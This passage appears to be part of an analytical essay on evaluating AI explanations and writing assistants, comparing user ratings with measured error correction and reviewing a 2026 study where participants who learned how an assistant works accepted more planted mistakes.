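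Schuff and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision-support systems as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. Their ratings didn't predict their performance. In 2026, Furuhashi and colleagues found a similar mismatch for one style of feedback but not for another. Together, these studies suggest that ratings can identify very bad explanations but are a poor way to choose between two decent ones.

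### When understanding the tool goes with more errors

People who understand a writing tool better can still miss more of its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested the next sentence. Half first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, and the others watched a nine-minute version that also described how it produces its suggestions. In both groups, two of every five suggestions contained a planted grammar or spelling mistake.

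This study is about understanding a system, whereas xTower's raters scored how well they understood a single error. Nobody explained any of the planted mistakes to the participants.

| | How to use it | Also how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the tool answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
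| "Easy to use", out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 |

The group that learned how the tool works also wrote letters with more errors, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was a moderate 0.67 standard deviations. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite and report a one-sided test. A two-sided test is more appropriate because the result contradicts their prediction, and it gives a p-value of about 0.025 (author's calculation).

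The researchers suggest that knowing how the tool works made people trust it too much. That would fit the higher score for ease of use, but the evidence is weak. In their pilot study with eight people, the difference went the other way, with mistakes in 22% of the suggestions accepted by those who learned only how to use the tool and 11% for the others. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the difference in the percentages wasn't significant (p = 0.084). The difference per word was significant (p = 0.015), but its p-value rose to 0.073 after the researchers took native language into account. Only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group.

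The longer video may also have tired people. About a fifth of those who watched it answered that the assistant doesn't rely on AI, a mistake nobody made after the short video. The researchers think these participants misread the question, and people who misread a question might also overlook a misspelling.

Both groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that understanding a tool better makes people more careful with it, but it doesn't show that this understanding does harm.

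### In defence of ratings

The best argument for ratings is that they cost less than an experiment. Four people rated all 182 explanations in xTower's helpfulness study. An experiment would need about 350 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result if the share of errors fixed rose from 60% to 70% (author's calculation, treating attempts as independent). With two planted errors per 200-word text, as in the Leiden study, each group would have to edit about 35,000 words, which few developers will pay for each time they change a prompt.

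A developer who stops using ratings will probably use an automatic score instead, which may be worse. Schuff and colleagues found that such scores agreed poorly with people's judgments of explanations for question-answering systems. In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, similarity to a human-written explanation barely predicted whether an explanation helped.

Ratings also measure things that a count of corrections misses. Half of the Leiden translators said that suggestions reduced their effort, which matters to someone who edits eight hours a day even if the final text is no better. Schuff and colleagues also point out that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them.

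Users' willingness to use a tool can matter more than the quality of its explanations. In the university English course, students viewed only about 13% of the comments on their writing. If reading a comment raised the chance of correcting an error from 50% to 90%, the overall correction rate would rise by only about 5 percentage points at that level of use (author's calculation). A slightly less informative comment that twice as many students read could lead to more corrections. Ratings from people who opened a comment don't show how many others would open it.

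In the Leiden study, how useful translators found the suggestions correlated at 0.67 with how many they accepted. With only 16 edited texts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9 (author's calculation, treating the texts as independent). This is direct evidence that ratings can indicate whether people will take a tool's advice, but much weaker evidence about whether the translators corrected more errors.
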